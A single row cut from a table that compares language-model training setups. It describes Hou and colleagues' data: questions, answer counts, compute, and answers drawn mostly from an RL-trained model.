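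| Hou and colleagues, all rollouts | Questions, number of answers and approximate compute for model updates | Answers: mostly from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, with wrong ones imitated by SFT and discouraged by reinforcement learning |
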